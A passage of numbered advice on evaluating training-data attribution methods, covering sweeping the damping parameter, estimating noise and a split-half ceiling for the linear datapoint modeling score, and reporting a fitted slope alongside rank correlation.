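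3. **Sweep the damping for every matrix.** Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one influence method. They also found that TRAK's LDS appeared to get worse with more projection dimensions only because the damping was too low. A fair sweep covers several powers of ten and ends with the gradient product, the limit of large λ. One set of retrained models should serve to choose λ and another to report the result.

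4. **Measure the noise in the comparison.** Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models per experiment. With 50 models, a worthless score has a rank correlation with a standard deviation of about 0.14 on a single test example. Splitting the seeds into two halves and correlating their average outcomes also gives a ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.64, even a perfect prediction would correlate at only about 0.8 with either half.

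5. **Report both rank and scale.** Because the LDS ignores the scale of the scores, one should also fit a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones. Its slope should be close to 1. In the weakly penalised simulations of Zou and colleagues, plain influence ranked the examples well, but the slope would have been far above 1.
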